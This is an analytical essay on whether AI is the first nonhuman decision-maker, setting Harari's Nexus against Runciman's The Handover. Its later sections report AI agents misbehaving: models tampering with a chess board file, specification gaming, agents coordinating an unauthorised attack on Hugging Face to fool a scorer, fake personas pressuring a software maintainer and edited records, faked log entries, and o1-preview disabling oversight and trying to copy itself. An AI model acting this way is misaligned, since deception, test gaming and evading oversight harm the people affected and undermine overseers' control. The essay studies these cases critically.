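# Is AI the first nonhuman agent, or the third after states and corporations?

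## Two claims about what is new in AI

The historian Yuval Noah Harari argues in *Nexus* (2024) that every technology before artificial intelligence (AI) was a tool for people to use, and that AI is the first agent because it makes decisions itself. David Runciman, a professor of politics at Cambridge, argues in *The Handover* (2023) that people have been building artificial decision-makers since the seventeenth century in the form of states and corporations, which makes AI the third kind. Harari's view implies that nobody has experience of living with artificial agents, while Runciman's implies that we can learn from several centuries of often bad experience with them.

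### A refused loan

A woman asks her bank for £10,000 to buy a van, and the bank turns her down. Suppose first that a clerk handles the request. The bank's rule is that nobody may borrow more if repayments on existing debts already take over 40 per cent of their income. The clerk works out that hers take 43 per cent and writes to refuse the loan. He may have known her for years and think the rule is foolish in her case, but his job is to apply it.

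Now suppose the application goes to an AI model instead of the clerk. Engineers have trained the model on the records of many thousands of past loans to estimate how likely a new applicant is to fail to repay. Her estimated risk is above the bank's limit, so the software sends the refusal without anyone having read the form.

When the clerk handles it, he writes the letter, but his opinion of her plays no part, and he would have written the opposite letter if the sum had come to 39. The managers chose the limit of 40, but they did so years ago, for everybody, and had never heard of her. If neither the clerk nor the managers decided her case, that leaves the bank. Some people will find that answer obvious and others will take it as a figure of speech. Much of the disagreement between Harari and Runciman depends on whether a bank can literally decide.

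Once the bank uses a model, its managers decide even less. They still set the limit on risk, but nobody chose how heavily an unpaid phone bill should count against a steady wage. Fitting the model to data determined that weight. So either the model made the decision, or the bank made it, as before, using a new tool.

Datta's *Did artificial intelligence deny you credit?* points out that the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give refused applicants an explanation, and that getting one was not much of a problem while humans made the decisions. The duty falls on the lender however it reaches its answer, so for legal purposes the bank refused the loan whether a clerk or an AI made the decision. But when AI replaces the clerk, the applicant loses a person who could point to the rule.

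### A break or a continuation

One of Harari's main claims in *Nexus* (2024) is that AI is the "first technology in history that can make decisions and create new ideas by itself", as he put it to Bruce Edwards in an interview for the International Monetary Fund's magazine. *Beware the AI bureaucrats* (Harari, 2024) predicts that AI bankers will decide who gets a loan, and that other AI systems will decide on university places, jobs and prison sentences. The owner of a printing press decides what to print, and the owner of an atom bomb decides which city to drop it on, but with AI the machine starts to make those choices, he argues in *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview with *Noema*'s editor, Gardels. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an essay for the bookseller Barnes & Noble, he writes that Gutenberg's press could copy the Bible but could not write a new commentary on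 it. At Davos in January 2026, he contrasted AI with a knife, according to Digital Watch's summary, *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity*.

Runciman claims that something like this has happened before. Profile Books published his book *The Handover* on 7 September 2023, a year before *Nexus*. He starts from Thomas Hobbes, the English philosopher who in 1651 described the state as an "artificial man", and extends the idea to companies, putting Britain and China in the same category as BP and Baidu. He argues that such bodies have powers that don't reduce to the thoughts and actions of their members, and he calls both them and AI artificial agents. Futurists speak of a coming "Singularity", a point at which machines change what it is to be human. Runciman calls the rise of modern states and corporations the First Singularity, and thinks AI may bring the Second.

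Harari and Runciman would therefore tell the story of the van differently. For Harari, the break comes when a computer replaces the clerk. He calls clerks, tax collectors and lawyers the "plumbers of the information network", people who have power because they control how documents move, and he thinks AI is about to take that power from them. For Runciman, the woman was already up against something that was not a person when she dealt with the clerk. In his introduction, he compares two ways of silencing an individual, who can be told to be quiet either because the group thinks otherwise or because the computer says no. The woman meets the group at the clerk's desk and the computer after he has gone, and Runciman treats the long contest over the power of groups as a guide to dealing with computers.

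Harari's account fits badly with a clerk who only did a sum, because the clerk exercised no judgement for the model to replace. It fits better with a loan officer who may bend the rule for a borrower he trusts. Harari's own history of bureaucracy is also awkward for his account. He explains that before writing, owning a field meant that your neighbours agreed it was yours. Once Mesopotamian officials kept clay tablets, it meant that your name was on one, and people who had picked the fruit there for years could lose the land to whoever produced the right tablet. That looks a lot like an impersonal system overruling the local people, some five thousand years before AI. Harari would presumably answer that people wrote the tablets and enforced them.

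Runciman's view has the opposite problem. "The bank decided, both times" is formally true, but it leaves out the one thing that changed between the two refusals. He acknowledges differences, and the first three chapters of his book discuss how states and corporations are both like and unlike AI. Still, knowing that the same bank sent both refusals does little to show why the second is harder to explain than the first.

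Runciman and Harari do not seem to have answered each other in print. Runciman's *The Handover* came out before Harari's *Nexus*, so it cannot be a reply to it. Harari may come closest to responding in a remark to the journalist Andrew Ross Sorkin, though he does not mention Runciman there. In *Yuval Noah Harari*, he grants that American law already treats corporations as persons, but calls this "to some extent just make believe", since executives, lawyers and accountants had to make all the decisions. He adds that an incorporated AI would need no human team.

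Both books are for general readers and are not technical works on the philosophy of action. A short review in Publishers Weekly calls Runciman's *The Handover* a "searching meditation". The Kirkus review, which dates the American edition to 14 November 2023, explains the First Singularity as the phase in which machines do our work for us, but that is not what Runciman means by it. A Guardian review of *Nexus* complained that the book says little about capitalism. This matters more than usual here because corporations are half of Runciman's case.

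### The words

The two claims have never needed shared terms, so a few definitions will help, with the bank as the example for each.

Harari uses the term *information network* for people joined by the exchange of stories, documents and data. The bank is one, with its managers, clerks, rule book and files. So are churches, armies and states. In the *Noema* interview, Harari compares the people in them to the cells of a body, which have to cooperate as a single organism. This comes close to Runciman, because something with people for cells sounds as if it could act. Harari does not draw that conclusion. He is interested in what holds the people together, and his answer is that they believe the same stories.

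A *tool* is something whose use a person decides each time, such as a printing press or the calculator on the clerk's desk. A thermostat doesn't fit this definition, because nobody decides each time it switches on the heating. Yet it is also a poor candidate for an agent, since, as Runciman remarks, it has no knowledge of what it is doing or why. Much ordinary machinery therefore falls between Harari's tools and agents, and the claim that a loan model is closer to an agent needs an argument.

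An *artificial agent* is an agent that people made, either from people and rules or from software. Runciman thinks both kinds exist. Harari's claim implies that only the software kind exists, and that it is very recent.

A *group agent* is an organisation that one treats as having its own aims and judgements, distinct from those of its members. Every manager at the bank might privately prefer a limit of 35 or 45, but the bank's policy would still be 40, because that was the figure the committee could agree on. Runciman thinks people resist this idea for a bad reason. In *Lewis-Runciman transcript* (Lewis and Runciman 2023), a public conversation with the journalist Helen Lewis, he says that we look for human decision-makers because we are more comfortable with them, and that we have all been in meetings and wondered at the end how that happened. His example was OpenAI, the company behind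 ChatGPT, whose board had just dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Runciman attributed the dismissal to the company's odd internal structure and said it was a bit like being fired by ChatGPT. The example is not ideal for his purpose, because a majority of the board's six members voted Altman out, which is also what someone who thinks that only people make decisions would expect.

A *legal person* is anything the law allows to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. The woman and the bank are legal persons but the model is not, so she will have to sue the bank if she wants to contest the refusal. Legal personhood is separate from group agency, because a law can let a company own a building without anyone settling whether the company has aims. Governments can also extend legal personhood to new kinds of entities. Harari (2026), in *Se l’intelligenza artificiale guida le aziende*,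 reports that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, has announced a new legal category for non-human companies, which could own goods, hire staff, trade abroad, sue and donate to political campaigns, with or without human shareholders.

### Three questions in one phrase

Whether AI is "the first nonhuman agent" depends on what counts as an agent, what counts as nonhuman, and whether anything before AI was both. Harari and Runciman disagree on all three questions, and it is easy to mistake an argument about one for an argument about another.

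Runciman defines agency loosely, as the ability to act in the world. The bank easily meets that standard, since it lends, refuses, sues and forecloses. Harari talks about making decisions and having ideas, which is a stricter standard. The word has at least four senses in this debate, ranging from merely making a difference to what happens to being able to answer for a decision, and the bank and the model don't satisfy the same set. We therefore learn little from a verdict on whether the bank is an agent unless we know which sense is meant.

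"Nonhuman" is also ambiguous. It can mean "not a human being", which describes both the bank and the state, or "with no human beings in it", which rules out the bank because people sit on the committee. Runciman calls states and corporations inhuman, but he concedes that so far they have not entirely escaped their human origins and make-up. On the stricter meaning, he could agree with Harari that AI is the first artificial agent without human parts and still think that the more important event happened in the seventeenth century.

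Sheepdogs and horses acted long before there were banks, so the claim that AI is the first nonhuman agent can only be about artificial agents. Runciman says that modern states and corporations were not the first superhuman agents that people made, and names the Catholic Church and ancient Rome as earlier ones. He leaves these out of the comparison with AI because modern states and corporations can be copied from place to place, rather as machines can, in a way the older bodies could not. He observes that the same blueprint works in Denmark and South Korea, which have little else in common. That may be a good reason to start in the seventeenth century, but AI is then third only among artificial agents of a modern, reproducible type, and someone who counts the Church will get a higher number.

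A reader can also accept much of both books. Harari's best-known sentence is about technologies. Most people would not call a bank a technology, and for them AI can be both the first technology that decides and the third kind of artificial agent. The books conflict over Harari's remark about make-believe, that until now human beings made all of a corporation's decisions. Runciman thinks that is false, and it is hard to see how both of them could be right about the clerk.

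## Harari's claim that AI is the first nonhuman decision-maker

Harari's remark about make-believe corporations belongs to a longer argument about how people cooperate. The argument runs through both the historical and the computer chapters of his book, and it comes to roughly this:

Premise 1: People owe their power to cooperation in large numbers, which they manage by forming information networks.

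Harari's second premise is that stories and documents hold these networks together, but that until recently every chain of communication passed through a person who read the message, judged it and acted on it.

Premise 3: Computers can now make decisions and produce new ideas by themselves.

Premise 4: Computers can also pass information to one another with no person in between.

Conclusion: A computer of this kind is a member of the network, whereas a book or a radio only connected the members.

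Few people will quarrel with the claim about cooperation. The trouble starts with the person in every chain, and with the word "decisions".

### Stories, documents and the people who read them

In *Nexus*, Harari starts by asking how humans cooperate in such large groups. Chimpanzees usually live in communities of 20 to 60, and Neanderthal bands numbered a few dozen, because the members had to know each other. People can't form close bonds with more than a few hundred others either, yet the Catholic Church has about 1.4 billion members. Harari argues that two Catholics who have never met can cooperate because they know the same stories. He calls this a human-to-story chain, as opposed to a human-to-human one. Money works the same way, and he told Edwards that it is basically the only story everybody believes.

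Large networks can't collect taxes with stories alone, so they also need documents, and officials to manage them. Even the Bible depended on church bureaucrats, who selected, edited and circulated its texts. In the interview by Harari and Gardels, the example is an atom bomb, which a brilliant physicist cannot build alone. She needs miners, engineers and farmers, and they need an ideology that makes them want to take part.

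Harari also defines information unusually, as something that connects people, whereas most of us think of it as a description of the world, accurate or not. The online overview *Nexus* quotes him as writing that information sometimes represents reality and sometimes doesn't, "But it always connects." A horoscope that two people believe is information in this sense, and so is a false rumour. A medium can therefore matter enormously in his history even if all it does is connect people.

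His story of Cher Ami, an army pigeon, shows what he means by a person in every chain. In October 1918, an American battalion of more than five hundred men was stuck behind German lines in France, and American artillery was shelling it by mistake. The commander, Major Charles Whittlesey, wrote down his position, begged the gunners to stop, and sent the note off by pigeon. The bird, Harari writes, had no idea what information it was carrying. Whittlesey decided what to write, and somebody at headquarters decided what to do about it. (Harari adds that the historian Frank Blazich has since cast doubt on the story. Headquarters learned the position about twenty minutes before the pigeon arrived, and the pigeon may not have been Cher Ami.)

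Harari's claim has a weak and a strong reading, which differ in how much the person in the chain has to do. On the weak reading, a human brain only has to handle the information. Harari's prologue supports this reading, since it says that the Roman Empire, the Catholic Church and the Soviet Union all relied on "carbon-based brains to process information and make decisions". On the strong reading, the person has to use some judgement. The bank clerk who only compared a sum with a limit fits only the weak reading.

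Neither reading fully supports Harari's claim. If only the handling of information matters, machines were doing it well before AI, since punched-card machines counted the 1890 American census. If judgement matters, many of the officials in his history exercised very little of it. His best reply is probably that a clerk who merely applies a rule, unlike a card sorter, could still have done otherwise.

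The claim about computers communicating with each other adds something to Harari's argument, but less than it seems to. The online summary *Nexus, by Yuval Noah Harari* describes AI as the first technology to form chains of computers that bypass human intermediaries. Suppose the bank's model refuses the woman's loan, a credit agency's software records the refusal, and a phone company's software reads the record and refuses her a contract, all without a person reading anything. Harari would understandably call those programs members of the network. But a burglar alarm that alerts a computer at a security firm also bypasses people, and nobody thinks the alarm is a member, so the argument still depends on whether some machine in the chain decides.

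### Deciding without feeling anything

Harari's argument doesn't require AI to be conscious, and he doesn't claim that it is. He defines intelligence as the ability to attain goals, and consciousness as the ability to have feelings such as pain, pleasure, love and hate. Bacteria and plants respond to their surroundings in complicated ways and presumably feel nothing, but we tend to assume that intelligence and consciousness go together because people have both. According to Video Highlight's *AI has hacked the code of human civilization*, a machine-made summary of his 2026 Oxford lecture, Harari said that there is no evidence that AI feels emotions, though it can describe them convincingly.

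Readers have to piece together what Harari means by "decide". In the book, he says knives and bombs can't decide because they lack the intelligence to process information. In a July 2026 interview with the newspaper El País, he defined a tool as something you have full control over and an agent as an entity that makes decisions. He added that AI has ideas of its own, citing AlphaGo, the Google program that beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016 by inventing a new way to play. In his interview with Gardels, he adds unpredictability, saying that if you can anticipate everything a system will do, it isn't AI.

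For Harari, a machine decides when it takes in information and picks an option that serves some goal, without a person picking for it and without its makers being able to predict its choice. Most of this amounts to an *unmediated decision*, a choice among options with no human judgement between the input and the act. Unpredictability is an extra requirement, and most lawyers would naturally doubt that it is a good one. Dice are unpredictable but decide nothing, and a judge still decides a case even if she is so consistent that everyone can guess her ruling. Unpredictability does at least suggest that the programmers didn't make the choice in advance, which is probably Harari's point.

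Because Harari leaves consciousness out of what a decision requires, he can't use the bank's lack of feelings as a reason to deny that it makes decisions. He has to say instead that the people inside the bank make its decisions for it.

### What he says about states and corporations

Harari does say that only people decide, though not consistently. He says it of empires and churches in the line about carbon-based brains, and of companies in the remark to Sorkin about make-believe. But in his interview with Gardels, he explains that democracies are decentralised because corporations and voluntary associations, as well as private individuals, "make decisions by themselves" without asking Washington. In summing up his earlier book *Homo Deus* (2016), he also writes that animals, states and markets are all information networks, which absorb data, make decisions and release data back. Including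 markets is odd if only people decide, because nobody decides the price of wheat in a large market.

The most charitable way to reconcile these passages is to read Harari's statements that networks decide as shorthand. He thinks of a corporation mainly as a story. He writes that stories about currencies, corporations and brands connect the eight billion people in the global trade network, and nobody supposes that a currency makes decisions. He also recounts that when Stalin's son Vasily used the family name to frighten people, Stalin told him that neither of them was Stalin, because Stalin was Soviet power, the man in the newspapers and the portraits. Millions obeyed that figure without meeting him, but a living man still gave the orders.

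His comparison between the people in a state and the cells in a body makes this harder to defend. We consider a woman's decisions real even though her neurons produce them. Harari could fairly reply that a manager, unlike a neuron, has an opinion about the decision, but that reply doesn't cover cases where a committee settles on a policy that none of its members wanted.

Harari also accepts that AI is not the first human creation to get out of control, which concedes more to the other side than his slogan suggests. In his prologue, he traces the habit of creating powerful things with unintended consequences to religion, not to the steam engine or AI. He writes that gods are human inventions too, and that the spirits prophets summoned sometimes flooded the world with blood. He thinks AI is new because it makes its own choices.

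### Facebook in Myanmar

His main historical example is the part Facebook's software played in the violence of 2016 and 2017 against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in Myanmar. The software selected which posts and videos each user saw. Facebook had given it the goal of increasing engagement, which means keeping people on the site, clicking and sharing. Posts that stirred up hatred and fear increased engagement, so the software showed them to more people. In his interview with Gardels, Harari stresses that nobody instructed these systems to spread hatred, and that Mark Zuckerberg and others who ran the platforms didn't intend it.

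In the book he cites an estimate that software auto-played 53 per cent of the videos people watched in Myanmar, and he concludes that algorithms were choosing for the viewers. The figure covers videos of every kind, so it measures how much the software selected, not how much hatred it spread. Amnesty International's 2022 report on the Rohingya, *The Social Atrocity*, gives better evidence that algorithms spread hatred. Amnesty concluded that Facebook's algorithms had amplified content inciting violence against the Rohingya, but it blamed Facebook's owner, Meta. The company had built its business on engagement and, in Amnesty's view, knew or should have known what its systems were doing in Myanmar.

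No employee chose to put a particular post at the top of a particular person's feed. The software made that choice by comparing posts, which counts as an unmediated decision. It is less clear that the software decided to spread hatred. It estimated which posts would hold people's attention, and many of them turned out to be hateful. The company decided what the goal should be and whether to keep it after the warnings came in. It is misleading to present either the software's decisions or the company's as the only ones.

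The barcelona.cat review *Nexus* objects that Harari gives AI an agency it does not have, because AI depends on goals set by humans and, without something to maximise, is as useful as a computer in screensaver mode. I think most newspaper editors would find this argument hasty. If an owner told an editor to raise sales and left the rest to him, and the editor filled the front page with lies about a minority, nobody would say that he decided nothing because the owner had set the goal. Harari makes a related comparison in the Oxford lecture, where, according to Video Highlight, he describes algorithms taking over the work of human editors. The comparison is limited, because an editor understands what is on the front page and can resign over it.

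The example has another problem. Harari relies on the fact that nobody at Facebook meant to spread hatred, but Runciman could rely on it too. A company contributed to a catastrophe that none of its managers intended, which is the sort of thing one would expect from an artificial agent built out of people. The lack of a guilty individual therefore doesn't show whether the software or the firm made the decision.

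### GPT-4 and the hired worker

The other well-known example looks more like a machine acting on its own. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested what the model could do with some help. One task involved a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out software. GPT-4 asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to solve it. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 said that it was not and that a vision impairment made the images hard to see. The worker then solved the CAPTCHA.

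For Harari, this shows a computer pursuing a goal by means that nobody had given it. But a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and carried out the steps on the site, because the model couldn't use a web browser. The testers had also asked the model to write out its reasoning, which is how we know that it produced a line about not revealing that it was a robot and making up an excuse.

People therefore supplied the task and the website and carried out the actions, but the model produced the excuse about bad eyesight in response to the worker's question, without a script from the testers. This supports a narrow version of Harari's claim, but not the idea that a machine set out by itself to deceive someone. The model is also more than three years old, so the case doesn't show how much prompting newer systems need.

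### Pigeons, land mines and thermostats

If AI is the first nonhuman decision-maker, nothing nonhuman before it should meet the standard. Harari's own book contains a good test case. During the First World War, a Jewish spy ring in Palestine called NILI used pigeons to send coded messages to the British. On 3 September 1917, one of the birds went off course and landed at the house of an Ottoman officer. He couldn't read the message, but he worked out from the pigeon that spies were around, and within a month the Ottomans had uncovered the ring.

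This pigeon was not human, it belonged to an information network, and its choice of where to land had fatal consequences. Harari can exclude it as an animal rather than a technology. He also has a more interesting reason: the pigeon would have landed in the same place whatever the note said, whereas a ranking system's choices depend on the content of the posts, or at least on patterns in how people respond to them.

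Land mines are a harder case for Harari, who writes that with all previous inventions, "the decisions about its usage remained in our hands", and that bombs do not decide whom to kill. An army decides where to lay a mine, but nobody decides that it will kill a particular farmer, perhaps twenty years after the war has ended. In the El País interview, Harari contrasts such weapons with a drone whose AI could decide which of two buildings to crash into. The drone takes in far more information than the mine, which responds to pressure and either explodes or doesn't, but this very large difference is one of degree.

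A thermostat compares the temperature with a setting, much as the bank's software compares a risk with a limit. Both do this without a person, so Harari needs another way to distinguish them, and in the Oxford lecture he chose learning. Video Highlight reports that his example was a coffee machine, which is a tool if it follows a fixed procedure but would be an agent if it learned what you like and acted on it. Agents in his sense can also come up with things their makers didn't foresee.

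This resolves the thermostat case but raises a problem with credit scoring. For decades before lenders had models that learned from data, they used fixed formulas that gave a set number of points for a steady job or for owning a home. A computer that applies such a formula can refuse a loan without anyone reading the application. It is a tool by the coffee-machine test, because its makers could say exactly what it would do with any form. But it has already removed the person whom the other test requires in every chain, so Harari's two tests give different dates for the break.

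Harari's claim holds if he bases it on learning. AI is then the first thing people have built that makes choices based on a message's content, in ways its builders could not have listed beforehand. That is important, but it is a narrower claim than the one about knives and bombs, because machines that act without anyone choosing the outcome are much older than AI.

### From an alien species to a bureaucrat

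Harari has not always emphasised decisions. In *Homo Deus* (2016), he was mostly worried that power would pass from people to algorithms, and that people would become "a ripple within the cosmic dataflow". After ChatGPT appeared, he turned to language. In *Yuval Noah Harari argues that AI has hacked the operating system*, a 2023 essay for The Economist, he noted that older fears were about machines using physical force. He argued that a machine that can write threatens civilisation in a different way, because civilisation depends on language.

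That September, Harari compared AI to an alien invasion. He said people would be terrified to hear that an alien species was coming in five years to take away our control of the world, and that this one was coming from California (Fortune, 2023). His book a year later centred on the contrast between tools and agents. He drew the contrast again at Davos in January 2026, where he talked about AI that persuades and deceives in law, religion, politics and finance, according to Boston Global Forum's *Yuval Noah Harari at WEF Davos 2026* (2026).

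In the Harari and Gardels interview, Harari said that we should worry about AI bureaucrats and not the Terminator, and he later built his 2026 Tanner Lecture at Linacre College, Oxford, around the idea. The video's description calls AIs "native bureaucrats" because they can remember every law, transaction and scripture better than any person. Bureaucracy lets strangers trust each other on a large scale, and it depends on words. A system that is good with words can therefore take over a bureaucrat's work, and even decide on military strikes, without a body.

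In the lecture, Harari also answered the objection that AI only works in narrow environments such as chess and would be helpless in a jungle. According to Video Highlight's account, he replied that human intelligence also depends on surroundings that took millennia to build. He had earlier given Gardels the example of a tax lawyer, who is weaker than any lion in the savannah but more powerful than all the world's lions inside the American legal system. At Oxford he compared humans to the ancient microbes that filled the atmosphere with oxygen and so created the conditions for other forms of life. He argued that we have created a world full of data that suits AI and may stop suiting us.

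This is a better argument than the one about aliens because it identifies where a machine would get its power and doesn't require the machine to be cleverer than people at everything. It also explains why Harari now objects to companies run by AI. The Buenos Aires Herald's *Milei, Harari clash over ‘non-human companies’ as Argentina pushes AI legal framework* reports that no executive could go to prison for such a company's decisions.

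But it brings Harari closer to Runciman. An AI that takes over a loan office is powerful because the office already was, and because people were long used to having their affairs settled through files and signatures. Harari's comparison of lions and lawyers supports the same point. The lawyer's power comes from the system around him, which people built centuries before software existed.

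## Whether present AI systems decide for themselves

Harari's argument depends on the premise that AI makes decisions by itself, a claim he made most boldly at Davos in January 2026. He told his audience that people decide what to do with a knife, but that AI is a knife that can decide for itself "whether to cut salad or to commit murder". According to Digital Watch's transcript, he also said that AI can learn and change by itself, that it can lie and manipulate, and that the previous four years had shown AI agents can acquire "the will to survive".

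Harari's four claims, about learning, choosing, lying and wanting to survive, could be true or false independently. A chess program, for example, chooses its moves without wanting to survive. Harari offered little evidence for any of the claims in the talk, but two incidents in July 2026 gave investigators a lot of evidence. Both involved AI agents, which are systems that use an AI model to plan and act over many steps.

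### Learning

A language model consists of billions of numbers, which its developers set by training it and usually don't change until they release a new version. Likewise, until somebody retrains the bank's loan model, it will treat the next applicant just as it treated the woman who wanted a van, however many of its refusals were mistakes. In this sense, most AI in use does not learn by itself. This is a problem for Harari, whose coffee-machine test made learning the difference between a tool and an agent.

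A system can also learn without any change to the model, by keeping notes and reading them later. In one of the July incidents, agents that OpenAI was testing set up a message board that nobody had authorised. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how one of them, with little of its computing budget left, passed a file of its findings to a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget. The new agent used those findings to continue the work.

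So Harari is right if he means that these systems can build up knowledge without a person teaching them. He is mostly wrong if he means that the models change themselves, because developers still decide when and how to retrain a model, although they don't always get the behaviour they wanted.

### Winning at chess by other means

Early in 2025, Palisade Research, an organisation that studies the offensive capabilities of AI, matched seven models against Stockfish, a chess engine far stronger than any of them. The researchers told the models to win and gave them a text box to reason in. Morris (2025) explains in *Sore loser* that the researchers also gave them direct access to the computer so that they could enter their moves.

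The researchers ran hundreds of trials with each model. According to TIME (2025), OpenAI's o1-preview tried to hack the chess game in 37 per cent of its trials and DeepSeek's R1 in 11 per cent, both without hints. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried only after hints, and two newer OpenAI models, o1 and o3-mini, did not try. Only o1-preview succeeded, in 6 per cent of trials. In one losing position, it wrote that its task was to beat a powerful engine, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game". It then edited the file that recorded where the pieces stood, and Stockfish resigned.

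The researchers had chosen the goal, the access that made tampering possible, and an opponent that the models had almost no chance of beating fairly, but they had not chosen the tampering. The model's decision to tamper was unmediated, since no human judgement came between the losing position and the edited file, and nobody had suggested that way of winning to it.

"Cheating" may not be the right word, because it suggests that the model had accepted the rules of chess and then broken them, when it had only been told to win. Alfaro, in *A Pair of AI Models Purportedly Acquired Consciousness and Cheated at Chess*, complains that TIME's story implied a basic form of consciousness that drives models to be ruthless. The results can be explained without such consciousness. Palisade itself was restrained about its findings, and wrote that "we are not there yet" about the film scenario in which an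 AI takes control of all military and civilian infrastructure.

The percentages are also rough. Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, told TIME that developers routinely change their models without telling users, so repeating the experiment might give different results. In preliminary tests o1-preview had hacked more often, and the researchers suspected that OpenAI had since tightened the model's restrictions. If they were right, the company strongly influenced what its model "decided", even though it had never asked for the tampering.

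All of these models are now old, but the behaviour persists. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight kinds of task in which a model can score highly by doing something outside the intent of its instructions. Five of the eight were unrelated to coding. Every model they tested exploited such loopholes at a noticeable rate in most of the eight. Grok 4 did it most and the Claude models least. Reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for solving problems by trial and error, raised the rate substantially. Measures the researchers applied while the models were in use lowered the rate, but not to zero.

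The developers chose the training, but that may not make them the ones deciding. They were rewarding success, and the systems' use of loopholes was a side effect, much as hateful posts were a side effect of Facebook's goal of engagement.

### Seven hundred agents and a check that did not exist

The larger of the July incidents began as a security test. OpenAI told tens of thousands of agents to break into pieces of test software. It told each agent that it would fail unless it got in through one specified flaw. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

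METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days to find out what had happened. Their explanation is stranger than the headlines about a swarm of hackers.

The test's designers estimate that they accidentally made 30 to 40 per cent of its tasks impossible to solve by the permitted method. Agents stuck with such tasks soon found a way to work out the correct answers without breaking in, and could have submitted them for full marks. But they had read the published paper about the test and concluded from it that an automatic scorer would check the record of their work and disqualify anyone who had taken a shortcut. OpenAI had never installed that check, but the agents spent days looking for ways to fool it, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to try to learn how it worked.

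OpenAI chose the task, the permitted route and the size of each agent's budget. It also turned off the filters that would normally block hacking by one of the two models. One researcher told the investigators that the agents' training included cooperation with other agents in certain cases, which may explain why they took orders from each other so readily. Nobody at OpenAI chose the message board, the division of labour or the target. A single agent handed out roughly a tenth of the assignments on the board while it was active, and the agents that received them often passed parts of the work to others.

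Much of the agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised an objection to the attack. One noted that the user had authorised only the test server. Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope but went on: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few acted on their objections. One agent called the activity malicious and stayed out of it. Another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher to ask for data access, on the grounds that this would be social engineering (manipulating people to get past security). The agent that had proposed the email dropped the idea.

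Unlike the bank's clerk, who only did a sum and had nothing to weigh, these agents faced a reason not to act. Most acted anyway, but some did not. This is closer to an ordinary decision than anything Facebook's software did in Myanmar.

METR admits that the evidence has weaknesses. The investigators had about 1,300 records, most of them extremely long, so they relied on AI agents to read them. Those agents made mistakes, and they ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. The investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. More generally, the reasons a model writes down may not be what produced its next action, just as people sometimes explain their behaviour with reasons that had little to do with it.

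### Lying to a stranger

The other July incident happened at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute ran seven models through simulated computer networks 122 times in all, each time with a security challenge to solve. In 10 of those runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations on the internet, for a total of 19 actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in about one in five of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The remaining five models took no such actions in their 44 runs combined.

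In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It used several invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute has found no evidence of real harm. Scientific American reports that the institute considered this its clearest example of an AI agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so. Nobody had suggested that this agent approach the maintainer, whereas a researcher had steered GPT-4 towards the worker it misled in 2023.

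The institute had still created many of the conditions for this behavior. It had given the agents open access to the internet and switched off the developers' filters to measure what the models could do. It had not told them to avoid deceiving people, because this had not seemed necessary with earlier models. In some runs, a wording mistake also led the agent to believe that the challenge couldn't be solved within the rules. The mistake can't fully explain the behavior, since agents also behaved this way in some runs with the correct instructions.

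Whether the agent lied depends on its intent, since people usually count something as a lie only if the speaker means someone to believe it. The invented people were useful only if someone believed they were real, so the agent's conduct fairly easily meets that test. But AISI can't say when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, and describes the evidence so far as mixed. If the agent thought the maintainer was a character in the exercise, it was closer to a poker player bluffing than to a fraudster, though the maintainer was real either way.

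METR found that agents at OpenAI had also faked entries in about 7 per cent of the records. Every faked entry was a small trial of a technique for fooling the scorer. METR found very little reasoning about hiding anything from people, although some agents gave malicious files harmless-sounding descriptions.

Harari's claim that AI has learned to lie therefore holds up fairly well, provided that lying means producing falsehoods because they will mislead. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier calls this kind of conduct "genie behavior", presumably after the genie who grants a wish to the letter and makes the wisher regret it. The comparison roughly fits the two incidents, in which people set the goal and the AI chose how to pursue it.

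### A will to survive

At Davos, Harari said that four billion years of evolution show that anything that wants to survive learns to lie and manipulate. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) describes this as perhaps a skewed view of evolution and asks whether a machine can want anything. Even if Harari were right about evolution, it would not follow that whatever lies wants to survive. The agents in July, for example, produced falsehoods to pass a test.

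Some evidence supports his view. TIME describes an experiment from December 2024 in which o1-preview, faced with deactivation, disabled its oversight mechanisms and tried unsuccessfully to copy itself to another server. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told the magazine that he was worried about emerging signs of "self preservation". But the article also offers a simpler explanation. A system pursuing a goal can't finish its task once it is switched off, so it may resist even if it places no value on its own existence.

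The two explanations predict different behavior when stopping serves the goal better than carrying on. A system that wants to survive should resist stopping, while one that only wants to finish the task should stop.

The Hugging Face incident comes close to testing this. To learn more about the scorer, the group needed experiments that would probably ruin the run of any agent that tried them. METR found that agents volunteered, especially those that had little budget left or believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway. One went ahead after another agent told it to do so only if it accepted "permadeath", a term from video games. A second had a very large budget left and worried about forfeiting its chance, but other agents persuaded it, and it concluded, "Sacrifice rational." But another agent called off an experiment minutes before submitting its work because the experiment might have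 kept it from passing.

These agents protected their chance of passing the test. Once they thought that chance had gone, many were willing to end their own runs to improve the chances of others. This counts against a will to survive but doesn't disprove one, because soldiers who want to live also volunteer for dangerous missions. Ending a run is also not much like dying when thousands of other copies of the same model are still at work. Harari could say that the group, rather than any one agent, was trying to survive, but METR describes a group trying to beat a scorer.

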